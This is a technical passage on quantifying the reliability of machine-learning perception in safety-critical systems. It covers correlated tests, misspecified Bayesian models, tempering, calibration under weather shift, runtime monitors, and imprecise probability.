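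Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 4.7 in 100,000. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that limit to one in ten, about 2,000 times higher. This happens because a system that fails one time in ten would still pass the whole series with probability 0.9 if its results were perfectly correlated, so passing is only weak evidence against that failure rate.

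A few failures can help, because a system that fails once and then succeeds can't have perfectly correlated outcomes. Further successes can then eventually restore confidence, although it may take a great many. Confidence also avoids the fall if the system might have no faults, since a faultless system would produce a clean record of any length. With 90% prior confidence in faultlessness and a 1% doubt, confidence would level off at about 98.9%. As with confidence bootstrapping, this argument suits only simple systems.

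In 2026, Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall with a model that separates false alarms from missed hazards. The probability of each outcome could depend on the previous outcome, and the assessor had a stated level of confidence that outcomes were independent. Results were lower when the assessor had less confidence in independence. The independent and dependent models agreed for longer when the assessor started with more confidence in both independence and the target. Long stretches of easy driving could produce such a record in practice.

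These models still simplify dependence a great deal, because both assume that only the previous outcome affects the next one and that the strength of this effect never changes. Neither model fits a car that meets the same icy bridge every winter morning. The fall to zero is also a worst case, so it doesn't show that a long clean record means danger. But however many trials there were, the assessor still needs evidence that they were a real test.

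### Possibilities the model leaves out

An aircraft might turn by mistake onto a taxiway that runs parallel to the runway and has its own painted centreline. The network would report "centre", which is correct for the taxiway, and the model would assign a higher probability to the aircraft being in the middle of the runway. If every state in the model is a position on the runway, no image can raise the probability that the aircraft is somewhere else.

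A state with a prior of zero is as unreachable as one left out of the model, but enough evidence can make a state with a very small prior probable. Suppose "off the runway" starts with a probability of one in a million and "centre" has the rest. Each "edge" report favours "off" by 0.9 to 0.1, so after seven in a row the probability of "off" is about 83%.

Zeros in the observation model are harmful too. If engineers used the raw Boeing counts in a filter, a single estimate of "right" would rule out a left heading at that step. Adding a small count to every cell of the table prevents this, but only for the mistakes and states that the table includes.

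A Gaussian error model has no exact zeros, but its thin tails can have a similar effect, as in the Kalman filter example. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, an error of more than 3 m should occur about once in 500 million readings. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale, it should occur about once in 108. Suppose the sensor reads 3 m, and the aircraft is either on the centreline or 3 m away from it. The reading favours the second position by about 66 million to one under the Gaussian and by 169 to one under the t-distribution. If the odds were already 10,000 to one that the aircraft was near the centreline, a single faulty reading would reverse them under the Gaussian but not under the t-distribution.

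The shape of the tail matters this much because the logarithm in the divergence grows without limit as a predicted probability approaches zero. Jewson warns that slightly changing the tails, or removing one outlier, can therefore lead to very different conclusions. Even the t-distribution's tails are sometimes too thin for outliers to be ignored. Other methods replace the log-likelihood with a loss that gives less weight to surprising readings, but they are somewhat less precise when the model is right. In safety work, a surprising reading may be a glitch or the first sign that the aircraft has left its path, so a method that discounts outliers needs some other way to detect a real departure. Thick tails also don't help against a steady bias, which produces no outliers.

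Attackers are harder to model than fog because they can choose when and how the sensor fails. Suppose someone paints a false centreline near the edge, so that an aircraft there always gets "centre" reports. If engineers give this a 5% probability and start with even odds between the two positions, the probability that the aircraft is in the centre is 79% after one "centre" report, 93% after three in a row and 71% after 20. Confidence falls because an aircraft in the centre should have received about two mistaken reports in 20. Engineers cannot measure the 5% in advance, since attackers may respond to the defences they see. An attacker could also remove the clue by copying the sensor's normal mistakes. A probability based on past error frequencies is therefore weak evidence of safety against an intelligent opponent.

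### Giving the evidence less weight

One popular repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, often called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. The result is called a tempered posterior. For the three near-copy reports, η = 1/3 gives exactly the right answer, 81.8%, because it makes three reports count as one.

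Tempering works less well against the fog because no single η corrects both kinds of report. A "centre" report should favour the centre by 0.9 to 0.6, which requires an η of about 0.27. An "edge" report should favour the edge by 0.4 to 0.1, which requires an η of about 0.67. Jewson notes that, more generally, one learning rate usually can't give the right uncertainty for every unknown in a model.

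Tempering also doesn't usually change what the belief converges to. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) shows that tempered and ordinary posteriors, when they converge, settle on the same possibilities even if the model is wrong. With η = 0.27, after the 100 foggy reports, the program would still assign 87% probability, instead of 99.9%, to the centre, which is the wrong position. The lower confidence leaves more time to notice the error.

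Tempering can help more when ordinary Bayes fails to reach even the least bad answer. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built an example in which the right curve was a flat line. About half the data points were scattered randomly around the line, and the rest lay at a single point on it. The model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The exact points caused ordinary Bayes to give more weight to increasingly complicated curves as the data grew, and its predictions were poor. With 100 points and curves of up to degree 50, a tempered version with η of about 0.4 predicted well.

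Grünwald and van Ommen chose η with a method called SafeBayes, which tests how well each value of η predicts each data point from the earlier ones. Their first idea was to put a prior on η and learn it by Bayes' rule, but in their tests this did not temper nearly enough. SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong and almost as well when it was right. They say that whether the failure occurs with real data needs further study. SafeBayes also needs outcomes to compare with its predictions, and past outcomes from clear days can't provide the right η for fog.

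There is no agreed way to choose η. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists several approaches, including calibrating the intervals against repeated samples and minimising the expected prediction error. According to *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025), these approaches reflect different goals. An assessor could therefore get several defensible values of η from the same data, and would have to explain why the chosen one suits a safety decision.

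### Checking the model against its own predictions

Engineers can also compare the sensor's reports with what the model predicts. After the 100 foggy reports, the program calculates a 99.9% probability that the aircraft is in the centre. If it were there, the model would predict about 90 "centre" reports, with a standard deviation of three. There were only 60, which is ten standard deviations too few. Counting the reports therefore reveals an error that the posterior probability doesn't show.

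The count reveals the error because 60% is far from any rate the model predicts. If fog raised the rate of "centre" reports at the edge to 90%, the readings would look exactly like those from the centre, and no check on them could reveal the mistake. A check on only three reports is also nearly useless, because the model predicts three "centre" reports in a row 73% of the time when the aircraft is in the centre. If neighbouring frames are correlated, the count varies more than the check assumes, which leads to false alarms.

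A check can be uninformative for less obvious reasons. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, examined a proposal to use the smallest learning rate η for which the data pass a predictive check. In a standard linear model with Gaussian errors of known size and a flat prior, the result is the same for every η. If the size of the errors is unknown and the prior is the usual "uninformative" one, the result depends only on η, the number of data points and the number of unknowns, so anyone could work out the chosen η before collecting the data. In Le's simulations, this choice produced 90% intervals that contained 97% to 99% of new values and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from choosing η on held-out data. The finding concerns one check in one family of models, but engineers should confirm that data can fail a check before they rely on a pass.

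### Leaving room for a wrong model

Another fix is to represent this doubt as an extra state in the model, "the model is wrong". Suppose that "centre" and "edge" reports are equally likely in this state, and that its prior is only one in a million. After the 100 foggy reports, its posterior is above 99.9999%, because the observed 60 to 40 split is far closer to an even split than to the 90 to 10 or 20 to 80 that the other states predict. An aircraft could be designed to stop when this posterior is high.

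The extra state needs its own observation model, and a poor choice can make the state useless. If that model gives each report even odds of being "centre", three "centre" reports in a row have probability 0.125, compared with 0.729 for a genuine centre position. The three misleading reports in fog would therefore raise the program's computed confidence in its assumed error model. Engineers also have to decide how safe to consider the aircraft if the assumed model is wrong. Counting the extra state as unsafe is cautious, but the assurance measure then depends directly on that state's prior probability, which is hard to justify with data.

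A more specific addition works better when engineers can name the cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance of fog and that fog, if present, affects all three frames. The probability of three false "centre" reports at the edge is 0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 0.6³ = 0.0288, and the probability of the centre is 96.2%. If the model treated the weather as independent in each frame, it would miss the connection between the errors and give 98.1%. Salako and Zhao use the same idea for dependent trials. They keep the original model as a special case of a slightly more general one and check whether the conclusion still holds. If someone doubts the larger model, they can repeat the process, though it still relies on somebody thinking of the right thing to add.

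### Using bounds

Engineers who can't assign a probability to the fog can use a range for the error rate. If the rate of false "centre" reports at the edge is between 0.2 and 0.6, one report gives a probability between 60% and 81.8% that the aircraft is at the centre. Three independent reports give between 77.1% and 98.9%. If the engineers can't rule out that the three frames are copies, the lower end falls back to 60%. An aircraft that needs 95% confidence to continue would have to slow down or find better evidence, whereas it would have continued if the engineers had used only the 98.9% figure.

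A bound is valid only if the assumed range of error rates contains the true rate in the aircraft's current conditions. Confidence intervals from clear-weather images don't ensure this, because they account for the small sample but not for fog. A range wide enough to be safe may make the bound uninformative. If the false "centre" rate could be as high as 0.9, a "centre" report might be equally likely in both positions, and the lower limit would stay at the 50% the engineers started with.

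## What happens when operating conditions or the system change?

Tests in clear weather can greatly underestimate error rates in fog, and both the conditions and the system can keep changing after testing. Winter comes, a lens gets scratched, the operator adds a new airport, or a software update replaces the network. Engineers then have to work out how much of their old evidence still applies.

### Why evidence goes out of date

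According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, evidence belongs to a context, made up of the system and its surroundings. Software updates, retraining and new hardware change the system, while a new city, different traffic or a new season changes the surroundings. A distribution shift is any resulting difference between the data engineers used to train or test a component and the data it receives in use.

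The mildest shift changes only how often each condition occurs. In the earlier invented example, 1% of images were foggy and the network's overall error rate was 0.38%. If foggy images replace some of the clear ones in winter and rise to 5% of the total, the same network's overall error rate becomes about 1.2%. Engineers who have kept a separate error rate for each condition can correct for this by weighting those rates by the new frequencies.

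Reweighting the error rates for each condition doesn't help if those rates change, as when a camera ages, or if the tests never included the new condition. Retraining can change every rate, and it may lower the average error rate while making the network worse in fog.

### Confidence scores in unfamiliar conditions

Most networks give a confidence score with each answer. A fall in confidence would be a reliable warning if the scores stayed calibrated in bad weather. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors only on clear daytime road scenes, then tested them on road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Results for three of the detectors are below. Accuracy is mean average precision, which reflects both missed objects and false detections. Calibration errors are in percentage points.

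| Detector | Accuracy lost in rain | Accuracy lost at night | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 24% | 54% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 19% | 50% | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 35% | 63% | 43.8 | 57.9 |

YOLO11m looks well calibrated even at night, but calibration is measured only on the objects a detector reports. YOLO11m found 36% of the people in the night images, compared with 55% in the clear scenes, and the people it missed have no confidence score. The bad-weather images came from a different dataset, so part of the drop may be due to different places and cameras.

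Adjusting confidence scores after training works less well once conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. In normal conditions, a standard correction cut a camera-based detector's calibration error from 8.6 to 3.0 points, but across ten kinds of simulated sensor damage and bad weather, the corrected error was 7.4 points. For a laser-based detector, the corrected error rose from 1.9 to 7.1 points. The paper's own method also accounts for how unusual a detection's internal features are. It barely helped the camera detector in the simulated conditions (7.2 points), but when the researchers trained and calibrated that detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, the method reduced the error from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

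Sensor wear and heavy cloud can do much more harm. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. In the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, and calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. Low accuracy is expected in such cloud, but a calibrated network would have had low confidence too. The networks that were best calibrated on clean images were not reliably the best calibrated under cloud. Neither averaging several models nor temperature scaling solved the problem. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

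Other results are more encouraging. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts, such as new medical scanners and new locations, on eight tasks. Networks adapted from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and averaging several networks helped further. However, improving calibration under shift often worsened it in familiar conditions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent networks tend to be underconfident in familiar conditions and better calibrated under shift than older ones. It also found that corrections made after training help less as the shift grows, and eventually make calibration worse. Engineers therefore have to check a score's calibration in fog even if it is well calibrated in sunshine.

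### Detecting unusual inputs

A separate monitor can check for inputs the network may not handle well. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built three such monitors for a network that finds the runway during landing. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the specified limits. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with those of the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections. The monitors are complementary because the first can't detect fog, which doesn't change the aircraft's position, and the second can miss mistakes the network makes on images with ordinary brightness.

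A classifier can label an unusual input correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose between the labels it knows. An alarm based on this uncertainty can therefore flag a familiar but ambiguous image, but it misses a strange image that the classifier confidently mislabels.

Detectors can also miss things that look obviously out of place. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. Most of the methods did worse when a foreign object's colour differed from that of the region the network relies on. For example, with a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, one popular method detected red ink on the skin much better than black ink. Changing the colours artificially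 confirmed that colour caused the difference.

If engineers have examples of failures, they can train a monitor to predict errors directly. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared such monitors with novelty scores, which only measure how unusual a network's internal values are, on a network that maps road lanes. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best novelty score reached 0.73. A monitor trained on failures reached 0.78 using the network's internal values and 0.83 using only its output. Combining the two gave no clear improvement. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so these figures may not hold in new weather.

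### A separate estimate for each situation

If performance depends on the weather, a single failure probability hides the differences. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide operating conditions into situations, such as "rain at night", and keep a Beta distribution for each. They tested this with a YOLOv12 detector and 10,000 road images with labels for weather and time of day. For people, success means detecting a person who is in the image, and the success rate is called recall. The default prior is uniform, and the estimated recall is the mean of the Beta posterior. Each estimate also comes with a

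stated uncertainty = 2 / (found + missed + 2)

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall does not show the poor result in fog. The 95% credible interval for recall in fog is wide, from about 10% to 44%, because there are only 22 cases, but all of it lies below the pooled recall.

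Herd and colleagues then combine the situations into one total, weighting each by how often it occurs. Because the weights came from the same images, the total is again 0.653. The stated uncertainty of the total is 21 times the pooled value for people and between 15 and 25 times the pooled value for bicycles, trucks and cars. They take this as a sign that pooling gives false precision.

That increase in uncertainty comes from the rules of subjective logic, the formalism the researchers use to combine the estimates. Bayes' rule alone would not produce it. If N cases supply both the weights and the recalls, and the overall recall is P, the Bayesian variance of the weighted total is about P(1 − P)/N, the same as for the pooled figure. The recall in fog at dawn or dusk is very uncertain, but this situation occurs in only about one case in 1,100, so its uncertainty shifts the total by less than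 0.01 percentage points. Even with the increase from subjective logic, the total is about as certain as an estimate from 1,150 cases, with a margin of roughly 3 percentage points either way.

The breakdown is the more useful result because engineers can apply it to a new place. If fog at dawn or dusk made up a tenth of cases in another city and nothing else changed, the expected recall would be about 0.61. Engineers could also restrict driving in those conditions or collect more foggy images.

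The researchers first checked the method on simulated data with eight situations, defined by rain, wind and time of day. After 5,000 steps, the estimates had moved close to the failure rates built into the simulation. They then varied the prior for the real detector. Raising the prior's expected recall from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the estimate in fog from 0.217 to 0.283 and hardly changed the estimate for clear days. These priors are weak, each with the weight of only two cases, but they still outweigh the data when there is only one case. The test set had one truck on a foggy night, and although the detector missed it, the estimated recall was one third.

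Mislabelled conditions are a bigger problem. In another test, the researchers moved up to half of the clear-day cases into harder situations. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose only moderately, but even a little mislabelling changed the estimate for fog at dawn. They report that the stated uncertainty rose too, and conclude that mislabelling doesn't make the method overconfident, but their formula implies that it can. If 1% of clear-day cases, about 42, end up in the fog group, the estimated recall there doubles to about 0.50 and the stated uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. Rare situations are especially vulnerable because a small fraction of the cases from a common situation can outnumber all of their own.

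Finer divisions make this worse, since ten yes-or-no conditions would leave an average of only 24 cases per situation. The total also covers only the situations someone has defined, as with Watson and colleagues' scenarios.

### When the situation is uncertain

It may be uncertain whether the car is in fog. In that case, CUBICS splits each outcome between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If situation A has probability 0.8 and situation B has 0.2, a failure adds 0.8 to A's failure count and 0.2 to B's.

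Bayes' rule would also take into account how likely the failure was in each situation. If the failure rate is 0.01 in A and 0.2 in B, the probability of being in A and failing is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the probability of being in B and failing is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The probability that the failure happened in A is therefore 0.008 / 0.048, or about 17%, and the probability that it happened in B is 83%, whereas CUBICS assigns most of the failure to A, the safer situation.

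More data doesn't correct this error. Suppose situations A and B are equally common, and a weather classifier always assigns 80% probability to one of them and is right 80% of the time. If the true failure rates are 1% for A and 20% for B, the CUBICS estimates approach about 7% for A and 14% for B, making the more dangerous situation look safer than it is.

The Bayesian split is harder to compute because it depends on the unknown failure rates. After one ambiguous outcome, the exact posterior is a mixture of two possibilities, and the number of possibilities can double with each further ambiguous outcome. A practical approximation is to calculate the split from the current estimates of the failure rates. In this example, that would be much closer to the truth than ignoring the outcome.

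### Reusing evidence after a change

When conditions change, engineers could keep all of their old evidence or discard it. They could also count each old trial as a fraction of a new one, which is tempering applied only to the old data. With a weight of 0.1, 1,000 old trials without a failure would count as 100, but the choice of weight is hard to justify.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* describes its approach as weighting the old evidence, but its formula contains no such fraction. The influence of the old evidence depends on how confident the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. In its example, a self-driving car has operated in a city in winter and continues in summer, with the same software. The assessor states three beliefs:

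- There is an 80% probability that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in winter.
- The same is true for summer.
- There is a 90% probability that the summer failure rate is no higher than the winter one.

The last belief is based on difficult scenarios making up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. This supports the belief but doesn't prove it. Summer would be riskier if its difficult scenarios were twice as dangerous as winter's, for instance because of low sun.

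The claim is that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. The method again uses the worst prior that fits the beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the published confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to 89.9%. By the paper's estimate, the winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

The published figures are too high to be worst cases. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs:

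| Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| Never fails | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Just above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 1 in 1,000 | 10% |

With 200 clean summer scenarios, this prior gives a confidence of 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it, so the record adds about two percentage points instead of five and a half.

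A longer winter record can lower confidence. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the same prior gives 75.5%, less than the assessor's initial 80%. Such a record favours the third row, in which winter driving is perfectly safe and summer driving is not. The assessor would need evidence that performance in the two seasons is linked more closely than the three beliefs require to rule this out.

Software changes are harder, and the paper leaves them to future work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier studies that carry evidence over to a new version by assuming it is better than the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter. It requires tests to use the same version of the software as the claim, and it considers reusing data from earlier versions probably infeasible for learned components because nobody can explain how the models work. Retraining can change a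 network's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict, so a general belief that new versions are better is weak support for reusing old evidence.

Some evidence is easy to renew, though. Engineers can run a new network on all their stored labelled images and count its errors in each situation. They can't use those images to test the whole aircraft, because a different network would steer differently and the camera would then see different images.

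### Forgetting old data

Engineers usually know when software is updated, but a camera can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Suppose a system fails in 1% of its first 10,000 trials and its true failure rate then rises to 5%. If every trial has the same weight, the estimate is only about 1.4% after 1,000 more trials. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in CUBICS, which never discounts old observations.

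A common remedy is to multiply the old counts of successes and failures by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new trial. If that number is 0.999, the total weight of past trials levels off at 1,000, which acts as the system's memory. A shorter memory reacts faster, but it makes the estimate noisier and limits what a clean record can prove:

| Memory, in trials | Trials until the estimate covers half of a change | Typical random error at a true rate of 1% | 95% upper limit after an endless clean record |
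|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 0.7 points | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 693 | 0.2 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 6,931 | 0.07 points | 0.03% |

Supporting a limit of one in a million would take a memory of about three million trials. With that memory, the estimate would take about two million trials to move halfway to its new value after any change.

Forgetting old evidence is especially harmful in rare situations. With a memory of 1,000 trials, the evidence about a situation that occurs once in 1,100 trials would never have the weight of more than about one and a half cases. Engineers could instead discount that evidence only when the situation occurs again, but they would then keep relying on old foggy images after a year in which the camera had deteriorated.

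### Detecting a change

Change-point detection keeps all the evidence until there are signs of a change. A simple version counts failures in blocks of 100 trials and raises an alarm when there are too many. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, the threshold has these effects, assuming independent trials:

| Failures needed for an alarm | Average trials between false alarms | Average trials to detect the rise |
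|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,400 | 135 |
| 5 | 29,000 | 177 |
| 6 | 187,000 | 260 |

Because the change here is large, engineers can make false alarms much rarer with only a modest delay in detecting it. After an alarm, they can start a new count and investigate the cause. If the alarm is false, they discard good evidence, but if they miss a change, they keep relying on evidence that no longer applies.

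A Bayesian version assigns a probability to each possible time of the last change and keeps a separate Beta distribution for each. Suppose a system with a well-established failure rate of 1% fails in 4 of its next 20 trials. If the rate has not changed, the probability of exactly four failures is about 0.00004. If it has changed and the new rate has a uniform prior, the probability is 1/21, about 1,150 times higher. The posterior probability that the rate changed just before those trials is 54% if the prior probability was one in 1,000, and 92% if it was one in 100. The method therefore needs a defensible estimate of how often changes happen. It also assumes sudden changes, so it suits a camera knocked out of position better than a lens that slowly gets dirty.

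Failures that matter for safety are usually too rare for either version to work. If the risk of a runway excursion rose from one in a million operations to one in 100,000, the first excursion after the change would come after 100,000 operations on average. Engineers have to monitor more frequent events, such as the barrier failures that Denney and Pai use to track practical drift.

Monitors for unusual images can also help, even if they are unreliable on individual images. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of images in normal conditions and 10% after the camera has deteriorated. A single flag is weak evidence of a change, but among 1,000 independent images, each from a separate run, the expected number of flags doubles from 50 to 100, a difference of about seven standard deviations. A clear rise in flags shows only that the images have changed, so engineers still need labelled examples to find out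 whether the network makes more mistakes.

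## Is a single probability distribution the right way to represent ignorance?

Engineers know little about a neural network's error rate in new conditions until they have labelled examples from those conditions, but a Bayesian assessor must still put a distribution on that rate. Critics object that a single distribution implies more knowledge than anyone has. They have proposed using ranges of probabilities, adding a separate number for uncertainty, or giving probability a much smaller role in the safety argument.

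### One distribution

A single distribution is always enough to make a decision. Once engineers have decided how bad a needless stop is compared with a missed exceedance, the aircraft can use any probability to choose whether to continue or stop. Engineers can also score the probabilities against what happened, for instance with the Brier score, to find out which models to trust.

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga defends single probabilities on grounds of consistency. Suppose someone offers you two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both earns $5 whatever happens. With a single probability you would never refuse both, because the first is unattractive only if your probability is above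 60% and the second only if it is below 40%. But if your probability is "somewhere between 10% and 80%", neither bet is clearly good, so you might refuse both and miss a guaranteed $5.

Defenders of ranges reply that you could judge the two bets together, or that it can be rational to miss some gains. The argument still matters for engineering, because engineers who reject every change whose benefit is uncertain may reject two changes that together would certainly have made the system safer.

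### A set of distributions

Imprecise probability replaces the single distribution with a set of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has a distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. The result is the range of the members' answers. In the earlier fog example, the probability that the aircraft was in the centre ranged from 60% to 81.8%. Conservative Bayesian inference reports the lower end of such a range.

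The width of the range shows how much probability the evidence leaves uncommitted. In the fog example, the probability is at least 60% for "centre" and at least 18.2% for "edge", which leaves 21.8% uncommitted. A single distribution never leaves any probability uncommitted.

A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed both get a 50% probability of heads. A Bayesian can distinguish them by how the two probabilities respond to new evidence. With a uniform prior on each coin's long-run rate of heads, one more head raises the first coin's probability to 50.5% and the second's to 67%. For failure probabilities, the width of the Beta distribution captures the same difference. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this difference doesn't justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

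The uniform prior also depends on how engineers describe the unknown quantity. Suppose they know only that a system fails between one and ten times per million operations. If they spread probability evenly over the failure rate, there is a 50% chance that it is above 5.5. If they spread it evenly over the average number of operations between failures, which describes the same thing, that chance is only 9%. These two distributions conflict, although a set can contain both. The philosopher Jake Chandler uses this kind of conflict to argue that no single distribution can represent complete suspension of judgement.

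A range of probabilities can be too wide to be useful. If the prior probability that a system is safe lies between 1% and 99%, evidence that is ten times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one gives a posterior between 9% and 99.9%. If the prior range runs from 0 to 100%, no amount of such evidence narrows it. Assessors therefore have to exclude some extreme priors, and they must justify that choice just as they would have to justify a single prior.

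A range may also fail to settle a decision. In the fog example, the probability that the aircraft is outside the 2 m band is between 18.2% and 40%, and the 30% threshold for stopping falls inside that range. Engineers can add a rule to act on the worst value, but the aircraft then behaves as if that value were the only one. Seamus Bradley, who defends imprecise probabilities, accepts that decisions under such severe uncertainty are "inevitably difficult". Ranges are also harder to score than single probabilities, because a range from 0 to 100% is never wrong.

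### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, puts the missing evidence into a number of its own. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief (support for the claim), disbelief (support for its opposite), uncertainty (support not yet committed to either) and a base rate (the probability of the claim before any evidence). The first three add up to 1. For r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

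belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

An opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, where a is the base rate and W is the weight of the prior, usually 2. The expected probability is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

Herd and Heinemann apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a base rate of 0.5, the opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters 2,335 and 107. A much smaller test with the same proportion of misses shows what the uncertainty adds:

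| Cones found | Cones missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2,334 | 106 | 0.9558 | 0.0434 | 0.0008 | 0.9562 |

With a fixed base rate and W, the opinion and the Beta distribution contain the same information. The main differences are that the opinion represents uncertainty explicitly and that subjective logic has ready-made rules for combining opinions across an argument.

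How sure we should be that the detector is good enough depends on the requirement, so neither number measures it. With this Beta distribution, the probability that the detector finds more than 95% of cones is about 93%, and the probability that it finds more than 97% is almost zero. Using 0.9558 as the belief that "the performance is sufficient" therefore confuses a detection rate with confidence in a claim. The 0.0008 also reflects only the sample size. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand for doubts about data quality, and the amount is a matter of judgement.

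### Penalising violations at once

Herd and Heinemann (2026) deliberately depart from Bayes' rule in their runtime method. They argue that a violation needs a prompt response because the safety claim may no longer hold, while a stretch without violations is only weak evidence for the claim.

A monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method turns the ten results into an opinion and uses it to update the opinion about the claim in two steps. First it combines the new evidence with the old, which for these opinions means adding counts. Then it moves some of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The second step comes from work by Herd, Kelly and colleagues on defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine a claim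 if true.

Suppose three of the ten frames are violations. The monitor's disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. If the second step moves that share of the belief, the update starting from the test results is:

| | Belief | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.956 | 0.043 |
| After adding the counts | 0.955 | 0.044 |
| After the penalty | 0.716 | 0.283 |

Bayes' rule involves only the first step, which barely changes the result because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The penalty has the same effect as turning about 585 of the recorded successes into failures.

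Herd and Heinemann tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with a YOLOv8 detector. In one run, cones partly hid one another and the detector missed several. Belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. In another segment, which had no violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time segment left more uncertainty because it provided little evidence. These runs show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but they do not test whether a given level of belief corresponds to a given level of safety.

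The criterion for success is also lenient. A frame with no cones counts as a success, as does a frame in which the network misses 40% of the cones, so both raise confidence in cone detection. The monitor can calculate how many cones the network missed only because the simulator supplies the true number, which would not be available on a real road.

Without Bayes' rule, the result is not the probability of anything in particular. If one frame in ten continued to be a violation, a Bayesian estimate of the share of good frames would approach 90%, whereas the penalty calculated above would reduce belief to about 35% after 12 windows and eventually to near zero. The order of the evidence also matters. Starting from the small test of 23 cones, belief ends at about 0.99 if a window with three violations comes before 1,000 clean frames, and at about 0.75 if it comes after them.

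Some of this is useful in an alarm, since recent violations deserve more attention than old ones. But the more a claim was tested before the penalty, the longer belief in it takes to recover. After the penalty in the table, belief takes about 11,500 clean frames to return to 0.95. Engineers can react just as quickly without the penalty, by making the car slow down after any violation or by using a Bayesian model that allows for sudden changes. With either method, they can still check the probability against outcomes.

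### Combining evidence through an argument

Dempster–Shafer theory, which is related to subjective logic and predates it, lets an assessor assign probability to groups of possibilities. For the claim "the hazard is rare enough", an assessor might assign 0.7 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.2 to "either". The belief in the claim is then 0.7. Its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it is false, is 0.9.

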